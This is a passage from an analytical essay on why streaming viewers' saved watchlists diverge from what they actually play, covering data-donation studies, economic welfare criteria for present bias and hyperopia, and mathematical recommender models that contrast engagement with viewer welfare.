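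Each file had only two fields, the title and the date, so it didn't show which titles the person had saved or whether they watched for two minutes or two hours. About 96% of the entries were episodes of series. Someone who plays the sixth episode of a thriller is mostly continuing a choice they made earlier, so most of the entries are little help in studying how people choose between serious and light titles. There were about 60 films per person.

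In Europe, researchers can get more detailed records because the General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to give people a copy of their personal data on request, which people can then donate to a study. Van Es, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring VoD Services through Data Donations*, surveyed 401 people in the Netherlands and asked them for their Netflix files. Participants had to request the file, wait up to a few days for it, download it and open it on the project's website. Software on their device then extracted the relevant fields and showed them the result before they decided whether to send it. Only 126 people (31.4%) completed the process.

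These files recorded what each person clicked on, when, for how long and on what device. Van Es and colleagues left out films and documentaries and analysed only the 51,635 interactions with television shows from 2023. They studied binge-watching, popularity and shows' countries of origin, none of which requires a record of what people had planned to watch.

Van Es and colleagues don't mention saved titles, and they warn that the files companies provide are sometimes incomplete or hard to interpret. A watchlist is personal data, so a complete copy of a member's data ought to include it, but a researcher would need to check a few real files before planning a study around them.

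Their results also depend heavily on what counts as watching. Participants started 1,196 different shows but finished an episode of only 779, where finishing means watching at least 70% of the running time. Netflix also used a 70% threshold until 2020, when it began to count a view after two minutes, which raised its average audience figures by 35%. Since 2023 it has calculated views by dividing the total hours watched by the running time. A viewer who gives up on *Schindler's List* after ten minutes and puts on a comedy has watched the film under the two-minute rule but not under the 70% rule, so the 70% rule is the right one for a study of broken plans.

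### A study that could measure the gap

To measure the gap between what people save and what they watch, researchers could ask participants to donate their watchlist and viewing log every month for six months. A single watchlist would overstate how often people put off watching films they saved, because many people presumably remove a film once they have seen it, leaving mostly unwatched films on the list.

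Each month, participants would rate the titles they had just saved on how much they expected to enjoy watching them and how much satisfaction they expected afterwards. These ratings would fit the want/should definition better than genre labels do, because people often watch documentaries for entertainment. The popular documentaries in Netflix's *What We Watched the Second Half of 2025* include *Unknown Number: The High School Catfish*, with 57 million views, and *Sean Combs: The Reckoning*, with 51 million, and probably few people watched either to improve their minds.

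On Monday the researchers would pick two titles from a participant's watchlist, such as a documentary and a comedy, similar in length but with different ratings, and ask which she would rather watch on Friday. On Friday evening, before she opened Netflix, they would ask which she would rather watch right then. The log would show what she played. If she chose the documentary on Monday and the comedy on Friday, her ranking had reversed before she saw the home page. If she chose the documentary both times and then played something else, the home page is a more likely cause of the switch.

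The researchers would have to count reversals in both directions. To allow for changes of mood, they would also have to ask the Monday question separately for a tired Friday and a rested one. For the remaining titles on the list, they could compare how soon people watched the serious and the light ones, counting from the day a viewer saved each title and ending the count if the title left the service.

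The main obstacle is the sample size required. Among Quickflix customers, ranking the more serious film first raised the chance of a reversal by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of about 11%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small at the 5% level, the researchers would need nearly 10,000 pairs of titles in each group, which would take 126 participants about three years at one pair a week. Detecting an effect as large as the 19-point drop in the 1999 film experiment would take only about 100 people in each group, so a modest study could at least test whether the gap on streaming services is close to that size.

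Netflix could do the rest with its own records. Aridor and colleagues classify the first play of each visit by whether the member found the title through a recommendation, found it through a search, had started it earlier or had saved it. They report how the share of plays from recommendations changed, but not how many plays came from saved titles.

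## Whether the advance choice is the better guide to a viewer's interests

A film service that knew how often its members dropped their plans would still have to decide whether the plans or the later choices were better for them. Researchers on want/should conflict mostly favor the plans, and they can use the discounting model to argue for this view.

The viewer ranks the same two films for the same evening, once on Monday and again on Friday. The rankings differ, so at most one can be right about which film is better for her. On Monday, present bias does not change her ranking, because all the satisfaction is still to come. On Friday, it favours the film that is more enjoyable to watch, even if that film gives less satisfaction in total. Monday's choice is therefore the better guide to her interests.

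In the earlier example, *Schindler's List* gave 10 units of satisfaction in total and *Jurassic Park* gave 8, so a viewer who plays *Jurassic Park* on Friday gets 2 fewer units.

### The long-run criterion

Economists call the standard behind this argument the long-run criterion. In *Doing It Now or Later*, their 1999 paper on procrastination, O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a period before the first one, in which a person has no decision to make and gives every later period equal weight. By this criterion, the option she would prefer in that earlier period is better for her.

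O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that such comparisons are "in principle problematic" for someone whose preferences at different times disagree. They use the long-run criterion partly because the usual alternative, the Pareto criterion, often gives no answer. The Pareto criterion treats the person on each day as a separate self and ranks one plan above another only if no self objects. The viewer prefers *Schindler's List* from Monday to Thursday, but because she objects on Friday, the two films are left unranked. O'Donoghue and Rabin think this gives too much power to a single dissenting self. They also find the long-run view natural because economists often use present bias to describe self-control problems, in which people pursue immediate gratification from day to day.

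Asking her again on Saturday wouldn't settle the matter. By then the fun of *Jurassic Park* is over, and if she counts only the satisfaction still to come, *Schindler's List* wins by 7 to 2. The should item wins this comparison in every pair, even against a comedy that gave more satisfaction in total, because by definition it gives more satisfaction afterwards. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that nobody can choose past consumption, so choices can't reveal how much she still values having enjoyed Friday evening.

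### Grounds for setting a choice aside

Bernheim and Rangel also doubt the argument for Monday's choice. They describe two opposing views of such conflicts. One is that the earlier choice is the better guide because distance protects the chooser from temptation. The other is that the later choice is better because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and over-intellectualise it from a distance. The viewer's choices fit both views equally well, so anyone who calls β a bias is assuming that the first is right.

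Their own rule is to respect both choices unless there is independent evidence against one of them. Under this rule, one film is better than another only if the viewer never chooses the second when the first is available. The rule leaves *Jurassic Park* and *Schindler's List* unranked, but it can rank other films. Suppose a third film gives the viewer 2 units during the viewing and 1 afterwards. With a β of 0.5, she values it at 1.5 on Monday and 2.5 on Friday. She values the other two films well above that on both days, so they are both better for her than the third.

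The rule can also show how much is at stake in the disagreement. Suppose someone offers her money to switch films, payable next month, and each dollar is worth one unit of satisfaction to her. On Monday she would switch to *Jurassic Park* for more than $2, and on Friday she would switch to *Schindler's List* for more than $1. So whichever day's preferences one trusts, *Jurassic Park* with $3 is better for her than *Schindler's List* alone, and *Schindler's List* with $2 is better than *Jurassic Park* alone.

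Bernheim and Rangel would set a choice aside if the person had misunderstood her options, for example by overlooking some of them, forgetting a relevant fact or wrongly predicting the consequences. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, which does not show that they wanted to be hit by a car. In their work on addiction, they cite evidence that after repeated drug use, seeing something associated with the drug disrupts the brain's system for predicting rewards. They conclude that choices made in the presence of such cues are a poor guide to the user's welfare.

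Either choice could be a poor guide to the viewer's interests if she lacked relevant information when she made it. When she saved *Schindler's List* on Monday, she may not have known that it lasts more than three hours. By Friday she may have forgotten that she saved it, because the home page didn't show it. A researcher could check both possibilities with a few factual questions. Without such evidence, impulsiveness alone isn't enough reason to dismiss a choice.

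O'Donoghue and Rabin's point about the single dissenting self relies, in effect, on a count, and Bernheim and Rangel object that there are several ways to count. The viewer favours *Schindler's List* on most days, but counting how often she faces each kind of choice could give the opposite result, since she may choose something to watch at once far more often than she plans ahead. People can also choose best in an unusual situation, perhaps because their needs are more concrete when they are immediate.

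Asking the viewer which of her choices to respect doesn't help much either. If the service asks her on Wednesday whether to follow her plans or her impulses on Friday, her answer is another advance choice, like the one she made on Monday. The service therefore can't use it to show that advance choices are the better guide.

One result in their paper does support the long-run criterion. Suppose only decisions that settle a whole plan at once count as evidence, not decisions made in stages. Then the best plan for someone dividing a budget over time is the one she would have chosen at the start. If the first period is short, this comes close to following the long-run criterion. But the result requires a budget that she can move between periods in small amounts. A choice between two films for one evening doesn't allow this, so the conflict between Monday and Friday remains.

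### When the viewer is tired

The argument for Monday's choice also depends on the viewer having the same options on both days. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of the option, so eating a meal when hungry and eating it when full are different options. Tiredness seems to work the same way for films. If the viewer chose *Schindler's List* expecting a restful Friday and then had an exhausting one, she never ranked the options she now faces.

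Suppose that when she is tired, *Jurassic Park* still gives her 6 units during the film and 2 afterwards, but she takes in less of *Schindler's List*, so it gives her only 1 during the film and 4 afterwards. The totals are now 8 and 5, so *Jurassic Park* is the better film for that evening by the long-run criterion. This conclusion doesn't depend on assuming that impulses are wise.

O'Donoghue and Rabin define the long-run perspective as what a person would wish now if she were "fully informed" about her future behaviour. A viewer who saves a film on Monday to watch on Friday doesn't know how she will behave on Friday. The film she saves, which is all a watchlist records, can therefore differ from the one she would choose if she were fully informed.

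Tiredness justifies dropping the plan only if it makes the serious film worth less in total than the alternative, not just harder to start. If *Schindler's List* gave her 2 units during the film and 7 afterwards when she was tired, its total of 9 would still exceed the alternative's 8, although with a β of 0.5 she would play *Jurassic Park*. Someone who is tired every Friday may also wait a very long time for a restful one.

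The argument for advance choices also does not favour should items as such. A want item can be the better choice, as with the comedy that gave 7 units in total against a drama's 6. A present-biased viewer choosing in advance would value the comedy at 3.5 and the drama at 3, and would correctly choose the comedy. The argument therefore gives a service no reason to promote documentaries to everyone.

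### Too little indulgence

Some people have the opposite problem and indulge too little, which researchers call hyperopia, or far-sightedness. *Exerting Self-Control ≠ Sacrificing Pleasure* (Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh, 2020) describes studies by Ran Kivetz and his co-authors in which such people had to commit themselves to pleasure in advance. For example, they chose luxuries as loyalty rewards instead of cash of equal or greater value, presumably because they would have spent the cash on something sensible. A 2006 study by Kivetz and Anat Keinan linked such restraint to long-term regret.

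A hyperopic viewer might save a worthy drama on Monday, watch it on Friday and wish years later that she had spent more evenings laughing. Her records would show no preference reversal, yet both choices would be poor guides to her interests. Another hyperopic viewer might plan to watch a comedy on Friday, then feel guilty on the night and put on a documentary. Her advance choice would be the better one, even though it was the less serious film. Some of the roughly 670 Quickflix reversals in which customers returned the more serious film first may have happened this way, but the rental records can't show whether they did.

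Bitterly and colleagues acknowledge that hyperopia occurs but reply that people far more often feel they have indulged too much than too little, and that overindulging usually does them more harm. Their examples include choosing pizza over vegetables, smoking, buying an unnecessary designer handbag and watching television instead of exercising. Over many years, such choices contribute to obesity, cancer and a lack of savings.

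The case for trusting the advance choice is convincing for cigarettes, but much less so for light films. Rasmusen (2012) describes a model by Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi in which smoking has addictive consequences for the smoker's later selves, and cigarette taxes can make the smoker better off. Watching *Jurassic Park* doesn't cause comparable harm to health or make *Schindler's List* harder to watch the following week. Bitterly and colleagues' television example also compares watching with exercise, and by that comparison *Schindler's List* is the bigger indulgence because the viewer sits for longer.

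It isn't clear that over-indulgence is much more common than over-restraint for films, either. Among the Quickflix reversals, about 800 favoured the lighter film and 670 the more serious one. These figures don't suggest that nearly everyone errs in the same direction, though they don't measure how many customers thought they were watching too many comedies.

However, O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when a naive person keeps putting off a task that is unpleasant now and rewarding later, the small losses from each delay can add up to a very large one, even if the person is only slightly present-biased. They class seeing a film as an immediate pleasure, but a gruelling documentary may be more like their other example, writing a paper.

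If the viewer loses 2 units every Friday for a year, she loses 104 of a possible 520, or a fifth of the satisfaction she could have had from her film nights. That is probably an overestimate, because it assumes that the fifty-second serious film of the year would satisfy her as much as the first. A film she puts off until next month isn't lost, either. The loss is largest for someone who never watches any of the serious films she would have valued.

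### Regret and the viewer's own goals

Vosgerau and colleagues define self-control failure so that a person fails only if her choice violates a long-term goal that matters more to her and she expects to regret it. They therefore don't consider choosing pleasure a failure in itself, and a viewer who plays a comedy without having such a goal has not failed at self-control.

A review of 291 experiments on self-control and food found that two-thirds relied on the untested assumption that all participants put health above pleasure in the long run. None of the 125 articles reporting these experiments measured whether people expected to regret their choices.

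Vosgerau and colleagues also asked 413 people about a man choosing between chocolate cake and fruit salad. Of those who read that he chose the cake, 61.5% said he would not see this as a self-control failure. Of those who read that he chose the fruit salad, 85.2% said the same. In a second experiment with 805 people, some read that the man was trying to limit his calories and was sure he would regret the cake. Of these, 82% said he would see choosing it as a failure, compared with 9% when he had no such goal and expected no regret. For the fruit salad, the figure was 62% when he had chronic heartburn and a doctor's advice to avoid acidic food, and 8% when he had neither. The stories made the expected answer almost explicit. Vosgerau and colleagues partly admit this, but they say their case is mainly theoretical.

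A survey of 40 students at a Korean university comes closer to film choice. Of these, 36 said that academic achievement mattered more to them than watching films, but 37 said they would enjoy going to a film that evening more than studying. For most of these students, the should option was studying, and a documentary would have distracted them from it as much as a comedy. A viewer who watches *Jurassic Park* to relax after her exams isn't neglecting a goal of this kind.

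On this view, nobody can identify a self-control failure from a viewing log, because the log doesn't include the viewer's goals. She may have saved *Schindler's List* because she wants to understand the Holocaust, or only because a friend mentioned it. Even if she has that goal, watching a comedy one evening may set it back so little that she has no reason to regret it.

However, Vosgerau and colleagues' definition can miss regret that a viewer does not expect. A naive viewer who plays a comedy tonight fully expects to watch the documentary next week, so she expects no regret. She can do this every Friday for a year without failing by their definition, although she may be very sorry at the end. Measuring regret afterwards would identify some of these cases, but Vosgerau and colleagues point out that people also rationalise what they have done or give up the goal.

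It is also hard to decide which of two conflicting goals matters more. Vosgerau and colleagues list several answers from philosophers. Robert Nozick argued that the true preference is the one a person holds most of the time, which favours Monday's choice if one counts days. Jon Elster suggested that the true self is the one that can act strategically against the other. This also favours Monday, because the viewer can invite a friend over to watch *Schindler's List* then, and on Friday she can no longer prevent the invitation. For followers of Jeremy Bentham, the true self is the one that maximises total pleasure. This could favour either day, and finding out which would require measuring the pleasure.

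### Who decides what counts as a should item

The Quickflix study used the averaged opinions of strangers, rather than the customers' own, to classify films as should items. Those averages may be good enough to detect a pattern across thousands of customers, but they are a poor basis for deciding what would be good for one of them.

Whether two films form a want/should pair depends on the viewer's own satisfaction. A history teacher might enjoy *Kokoda Frontline* more than *Alien vs. Predator* while watching it and also get more out of it afterwards, so for her the films aren't a want/should pair. Someone who forgets *Kokoda Frontline* by the next morning has no want/should conflict either. A researcher relying on the average score would classify both viewers as torn between the two films.

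A viewer's own ratings would avoid this problem but have others. Before she has seen a film, she knows little about it except its reputation. Afterwards, she may give it the rating she thinks it deserves, as Netflix's staff suspected when they called such ratings aspirational. It would help to ask her separately how much she enjoyed watching the film and, some weeks later, how much she has got out of it since. Her answers could still be wrong, but they would describe the film's effect on her and not just its merit.

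The labels "highbrow" and "lowbrow" are also open to a political objection, because they rank films by cultural prestige, and viewers learn that ranking from critics, schools and other people. A researcher who classes foreign dramas as good for people and romantic comedies as indulgences may be mistaking a social hierarchy for a fact about human welfare, and so may describe viewers as lacking self-control when they just have unfashionable taste.

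Milkman and colleagues' examples of a documentary's later benefits give some support to this charge. Two of them, better conversation and a chance to impress one's boss, depend on what other people admire. In an office where everyone discusses a reality show, watching that show would prepare a viewer better for conversation at Monday's lunch. A new employee who finds the show tedious but watches it to fit in is choosing a should item by the formal definition, although the show would score low on a scale of cultural worth.

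Benefits that depend on prestige are still benefits. If the viewer gets a promotion because her boss likes talking about Holocaust films, her satisfaction is real, even if the process is unfair. But the benefit depends on who is around her, so it doesn't show that the film is good for viewers in general. It may also shrink as more people watch the film, because knowing about it becomes less impressive.

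The objection weakens the case for labels more than the case for advance choices. A service that relied on what each member had saved wouldn't need to know which films were highbrow. If a member saved a soap opera and then played a war documentary, the argument for advance choices would favour the soap opera. Prestige can still affect what she saves, because people also list films to express who they are, particularly if others can see the list. Wanting to be someone who watches *Schindler's List* might be a sincere goal or mild vanity, and she may not be sure which.

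### A nurse after a night shift

Consider a nurse who saves a war documentary on her day off and plays a sitcom after every night shift. For months, the documentary stays on her list. A simple reading of her records is that she keeps giving in to temptation, but suppose the two titles give her these amounts of satisfaction:

| | Documentary (during + after) | Sitcom (during + after) |
|---|---|---|
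| After a night shift | 0 + 3 = 3 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| On a day off | 3 + 7 = 10 | 5 + 1 = 6 |

The viewer is right to play the sitcom after work and save the documentary for a day off, because the two suit different occasions. Even with a β of 0.5, she would choose the documentary on a day off, by 6.5 to 5.5. If she hasn't watched it yet, that may be because she spent her days off with her family.

Now suppose she often has a free evening and spends it on the same sitcom. With the satisfactions in the table, she would do this only if her β were below one third, a very strong present bias. It may be more likely that the documentary means less to her than she thought when she saved it. A nurse who has spent the week treating injuries may not want to see more of them, whatever she felt when she read the review. The service could learn more by asking whether she still wants to watch it than by moving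 it to the top of her home page.

The case for her advance choice is strongest if she saved the documentary to watch after a shift. After years of night work, she presumably knows how she feels at eight in the morning. If she still thinks the documentary would be worth it, and expects to regret another sitcom, then both the long-run criterion and Vosgerau and colleagues' definition favour her plan. Bernheim and Rangel would still want evidence that her choice in the morning rested on a misunderstanding. For instance, each time she chooses a sitcom, she might believe that she will watch the documentary after her next shift.

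The service has no record of her rota, her reasons for saving the documentary or whether she regrets watching the sitcom. In all three cases, its records list one unwatched documentary and several hundred episodes of a sitcom.

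## Models of a recommender serving a viewer with two rankings

A recommender that maximises hours watched would show the nurse more sitcoms because she has already watched several hundred episodes. That may be what she wants, or it may keep her up when she would rather be asleep. Two groups of researchers have built mathematical models of this problem. In both, the viewer has a ranking that reflects what is good for her and an impulsive side that also influences what she does.

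*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models how long a viewer keeps watching. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) models which title a viewer picks. Both papers cite the Quickflix study as evidence that what people plan to watch differs from what they watch, but neither uses its data.

### How a session ends

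Kleinberg and colleagues compare a video service to a party host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl. In their model, the user watches a stream of items, such as clips or episodes, and two decision-makers share control. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. "System 2" is reflective and thinks ahead. Four quantities determine what happens:

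- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the viewer could do in the time an item takes.
- q, the span, is the chance after each item that system 2 wants another.
- p, the moreishness, is the chance that an item hooks system 1.

If an episode hooks system 1, the viewer goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise system 2 decides, and she stops if it has had enough. A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) episodes on average, and the viewer gains v̄ − W per episode. The second begins when system 2 has had enough and continues until an episode fails to hook system 1. It lasts p/(1 − p) episodes on average, and she loses W on each one because she gets nothing from it and gives up whatever else she could have done.

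Adding the phases gives the average session length, E[T], and the average net utility, E[S]:

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second expression is negative, the viewer doesn't open the service, and both averages are zero. System 2 makes this decision and correctly predicts what system 1 will do, so the viewer is sophisticated in O'Donoghue and Rabin's sense. The service observes T but not S.

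### Two catalogues with the same viewing time

Suppose two catalogues both have W = 1 and v̄ = 3. One contains nature programmes that nobody finds hard to switch off, and the other contains thrillers that end on cliffhangers.

| | q | p | Episodes she wants | Extra episodes | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature programmes | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Thrillers | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

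The average session is five episodes in both cases, but the viewer gets ten times as much value from the nature programmes. A service that measured only session length would rate the two catalogues equally.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that choosing each item at random from several sources averages the sources' values of p, q and v̄. A half-and-half mixture of these catalogues has a p of 0.375 and a q of 0.65, which gives sessions of about 3.5 episodes and a utility of 5.1. The sessions are shorter than with either catalogue alone, so a service that maximised viewing time would reject the mixture. But a viewer who now gets only thrillers would be much better off with it.

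Now suppose the service can adjust how moreish the thrillers are. With p at 0, the viewer watches 2 episodes and gains 4 units of utility. At 0.5 she watches 3 and gains 3, and at 0.8 she watches 6 and gains nothing. Above 0.8 she stops using the service. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever moreishness is the only thing that varies, so the level of p that produces the longest sessions leaves the viewer with zero utility. Because engagement rises until she quits "cold turkey", the service cannot tell from its viewing figures that she is about to leave.

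Moreishness can also benefit the viewer, however. Suppose whatever makes the thrillers hard to stop also makes them better, so that v̄ rises by 0.2 for every 0.1 increase in p. The viewer's utility is then highest at a p of 0.5, where she watches 3 episodes and gains 5 units instead of 4. But the service would maximise session length by raising p to about 0.88, where she would watch 9.5 episodes and again gain nothing.

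### When maximising engagement works

The paper proves that whenever the most engaging catalogue differs from the best one for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best one or have a longer span and a lower value per item. The second case can arise even when the viewer is not impulsive. Suppose p is 0 and a documentary series covers its story in two good episodes, with a v̄ of 3 and a q of 0.5. The viewer gains 4 units. If the producers pad the series so that v̄ falls to 1.5 and q rises to 0.75, she watches four episodes and gains only 2.

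Another theorem shows that maximising engagement does little harm if no catalogue is very moreish and all catalogues offer about the same value per item. For example, suppose moreishness, p, never exceeds 0.05, value per item, v̄, always lies within 0.1 of 3, and sessions with the best catalogue average five episodes. Choosing the catalogue with the longest sessions then leaves the viewer worse off by at most about 1.2 units out of roughly 10.

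This model applies better to episodes than to films. Someone who starts *Schindler's List* at nine o'clock is unlikely to watch anything afterwards, so it hardly matters whether the film would lead her to watch another. The model also gives no value to anything she watches after system 2 is satisfied, so a third episode of a thriller is worth nothing. That seems too harsh, since even the wrong film gave her 8 units of satisfaction in the present-bias example.

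### How a service could tell the catalogues apart

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out what kind of catalogue a service has, since the service will never have enough survey answers to rank every title. Among long sessions, utility rises with length if q is greater than p and falls if q is less than p. In the example, utility is 2 units higher for each extra episode in a session of nature programmes. Thriller sessions have the highest utility, about 2.2 units, at two or three episodes, and those of nine or more leave the viewer worse off than if she had done something else.

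A service could also ask people how much they had meant to watch. For the thrillers, the average answer would be two episodes, three fewer than they watched. Setting p/(1 − p) equal to that difference of 3 gives the correct p of 0.75. But Kleinberg and colleagues warn against trying to minimise unwanted viewing, because it is also zero for a person who never opens the service.

*Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a paper on social media, treats users' regret about a session as their own measure of the gap between what they intended and what they did. It also cites evidence that people regret actions more in the short term and things they failed to do more in the long run. A survey at the end of the evening might therefore pick up regret about watching the fifth thriller but miss regret about never having watched *Schindler's List*.

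Changes to the design can also be informative. In the model, a reminder to take a break is an item with low value, low moreishness and a long span. Suppose one item in ten is a reminder with v̄ = 0, p = 0 and q = 1. The thriller viewer's utility rises from 1 to 1.7, and the nature viewer's falls from 10 to 9.4. If many people leave straight after a reminder, the catalogue is probably moreish. Autoplay has the opposite effect from a reminder because it gives system 2 fewer chances to stop.

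Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to services where the viewer chooses each item from a page of titles. If a thumbnail appeals to system 1, she plays that title at once. Otherwise, system 2 picks the best title or leaves. If each thumbnail has a 5% chance of appealing to system 1, the chance that at least one does is 40% on a page of 10 titles and 87% on a page of 40. A longer page therefore gives system 2 better options but fewer opportunities to choose. As a result, a service that maximises engagement tends to show too many titles, although the paper also gives an example in which it shows too few.

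### Enrichment and temptation

One of the three researchers behind *Recommendation and Temptation* ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as the first disc of a Netflix subscription, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight. The film was no better on the plane, but there were fewer other things to do, and such alternatives are central to the paper's model.

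For each viewer, a title has an enrichment, u, and a temptation, v. (This v is unrelated to the v̄ of the previous model.) Enrichment is what she genuinely wants to gain from the title. Temptation is a pull that affects her choice but adds nothing to what she gains. On each occasion she compares the recommended titles with one outside option, such as going to bed, and takes whichever has the highest choice score:

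choice score = λC × u + (1 − λC) × v

The choice parameter, λC, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much weight she gives to enrichment when choosing. If it is 1, she always takes the most enriching option.

Present bias fits this formula exactly if u is a film's total satisfaction, v is the satisfaction while watching, and λC equals β. With a β of 0.5, *Schindler's List* scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5 and *Jurassic Park* scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7, the same values as on the night in the earlier example. The formula also fits other explanations, such as an exciting poster or a habit, and Anwar and colleagues deliberately do not specify the source of temptation.

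The proposed recommender aims to maximize the total enrichment from whatever the viewer ends up doing, on or off the service. For each title, the service considers the alternatives she might have that evening, works out what she would choose in each case, and averages the resulting enrichment. It then recommends the title with the highest average.

Anwar and colleagues prove that doing this one round at a time is also the best strategy over many rounds, provided the service knows everything except which alternative she will have. The proof relies on her always taking the option with the highest score, so a list of titles has the same effect as its highest-scoring title alone. That equivalence is hard to believe of a real home page, where people overlook titles and change their minds.

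### Adding one tempting title

Suppose λC is 0.5 and the service recommends only *Schindler's List*. On half her evenings, the viewer's alternative is a long phone call with a friend, and on the other half it is scrolling through social media. The service then adds *Jurassic Park*.

| Her alternative | Only *Schindler's List* | *Jurassic Park* added |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call (u = 9, v = 4.5, score 6.75) | Makes the call, gains 9 | Plays *Jurassic Park*, gains 8 |
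| Social media (u = 1, v = 7, score 4) | Plays *Schindler's List*, gains 10 | Plays *Jurassic Park*, gains 8 |
| Average enrichment | 9.5 | 8 |
| Evenings with a film | 50% | 100% |

The extra title doubles the number of plays and lowers her enrichment by 1.5 units. This couldn't happen in a standard model, because she would ignore any title that made her worse off. With temptation, the harm one title can do has no limit. A reality show with a u of 2 and a v of 14 would score 8, so she would watch it every evening and gain only 2.

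The same addition can also help her. Suppose social media becomes more tempting, with a v of 12.5 and a score of 6.75. If the service recommends only *Schindler's List*, she never plays it, and her average enrichment is 5. If the service adds *Jurassic Park*, she plays that every evening and gains 8. Plays increase in both versions of the example, so the service can't use them to tell whether the addition helped her.

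### Estimating the two quantities

Nobody can observe enrichment or temptation directly, so Anwar and colleagues estimate them from ratings and from records of which titles the service recommended and what the user chose. They assume that a rating also depends on a mixture of u and v, with a feedback parameter, λF, in place of λC, and that λF is larger than λC because people think more carefully when they rate something than when they pick it.

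The method describes every user and title with a short list of numbers and calculates each u and v from them. It then adjusts these numbers, along with λF and λC, to reduce both the errors in predicted ratings and the number of cases where an option the user rejected has a higher estimated score than the one she chose.

The service also needs estimates of her alternatives, because its records show when she doesn't choose a recommended title but not what she does instead. Anwar and colleagues assume that the choice scores of the alternatives follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which they estimate from the choices. They propose a short survey asking users how enriching their alternatives are on average. If C is a title's choice score and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance P that she picks it is Φ((C − μ)/σ). The expected enrichment from recommending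 the title is P × u + (1 − P) × the average enrichment of her alternatives.

One viewer's rating and choice scores for two films aren't enough to separate u from v. Suppose a comedy has a rating score of 8 and a choice score of 7, a drama has scores of 7.5 and 5, and λC is 0.5. If ratings reflect enrichment alone, so that λF is 1, the comedy is more enriching, by 8 to 7.5. If λF is 0.75, the same scores imply that the drama is more enriching, by 10 to 9. Choosing between these values of λF requires further assumptions, such as assumptions about how tastes vary across many users and titles.

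### Tests on simulated viewers

The main test used 1,000 simulated users, 250 titles and 100 outside options. After 25 rounds of random recommendations, each algorithm recommended 15 titles a round for 50 rounds. The new algorithm gave users more enrichment than recommenders based on clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone, even when it had to estimate the quantities from past data.

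Among the other algorithms, those based on clicks or temptation surprisingly did better than those based on ratings or enrichment when the service's titles were more enriching and less tempting than the outside options, because tempting recommendations kept users away from worse activities. When the outside options were more enriching, recommending tempting titles did harm. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a student who should be revising for an exam, to whom their algorithm might show a dull video to encourage the student to go back to work.

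Anwar and colleagues also ran a test based on MovieLens, a film-rating site whose dataset contains 32 million ratings by about 201,000 users. The dataset doesn't record which films the site recommended or which ones people declined. The researchers therefore generated the missing recommendations with a ratings-based recommender and treated each sampled rating as the choice of a film. If a user had rated a film that wasn't in the sample, the researchers counted that film as an outside option. They also set λF to 1, which means a rating measures only enrichment.

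After fitting the model to these data, they treated the results as the truth and simulated 50 rounds of viewing. Their algorithm again did best, but the simulated viewers followed the choice rule it assumes, so the test can't show whether real viewers follow that rule. Setting λF to 1 also assumes that people don't rate films by reputation.

### What a queue or watchlist could add

Neither model provides evidence about which ranking is the true one. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the person's actual preferences. Anwar and colleagues describe the decision as a choice of which self to serve. They suggest letting new users pick between their recommender and one based on engagement, and predict that everyone would pick theirs because the reflective self would be choosing. But users would also be making that choice in advance, so it couldn't show which ranking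 is the true one.

A rental queue could help a service estimate enrichment. If present bias is the only problem, the viewer ranks films by u when she fills her queue and by the choice score when she picks a disc. Suppose she queues *Schindler's List* first but plays *Jurassic Park* first. The service can then infer that *Jurassic Park*'s lead in temptation, multiplied by 1 − λC, is larger than the lead of *Schindler's List* in enrichment, multiplied by λC. It would need many such pairs to estimate the size of either lead.

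A streaming watchlist is less useful than a queue because it doesn't rank titles and may omit highly enriching ones. Neither records what the viewer would have done instead of watching, although the right recommendation can depend on it.

The model also handles changing moods poorly, because it gives each title a fixed enrichment and temptation for each viewer. Someone who sensibly watches a documentary one evening in five, and rates it highly, would look like someone who gives in to the temptation of comedies on the other four.

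Kleinberg and colleagues' model requires data on how long the viewer meant to watch. Ordinary watchlists don't contain this, since they aren't tied to a particular evening. A service could let her line up tonight's episodes in advance. If she lined up two and played five, the service would have roughly the comparison the model requires, though she may have kept watching because the series was better than she expected.

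### Later models and real viewing data

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look for a better signal in whether people come back. In their model, every visit temporarily raises the rate of future visits through a quickly fading effect of moreish content and a longer-lasting effect of useful content. After time s, these effects are proportional to e^(−b₁s) and e^(−b₂s), where b₁ and b₂ are their decay rates. In most of the simulations, b₁ was 4 and b₂ was 1. If time is in days, 2% of the first effect remains after a day, compared with 37% of the second.

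Agarwal and colleagues prove that the dates and contents of enough visits can separate the two effects. However, their proof assumes that what people see doesn't depend on when they visited before, whereas real recommenders update after each visit. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data. Films pose another problem, because a viewer might value *Schindler's List* highly and not want to watch anything else for a week.

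*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines whether viewers can train an engagement-maximising recommender. In the model, a viewer's system 2 decides whether to play a title and her system 1 decides how long to watch. She can refuse tempting titles until the recommender offers better ones, but she gives up some enjoyment in the meantime. If most other users prefer the tempting titles, refusing is worthwhile only if she looks more than r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)) recommendations ahead, where r(b) is her reward from the better title and r(a) her reward from the tempting one. With rewards of 10 and 8, the threshold is five recommendations.

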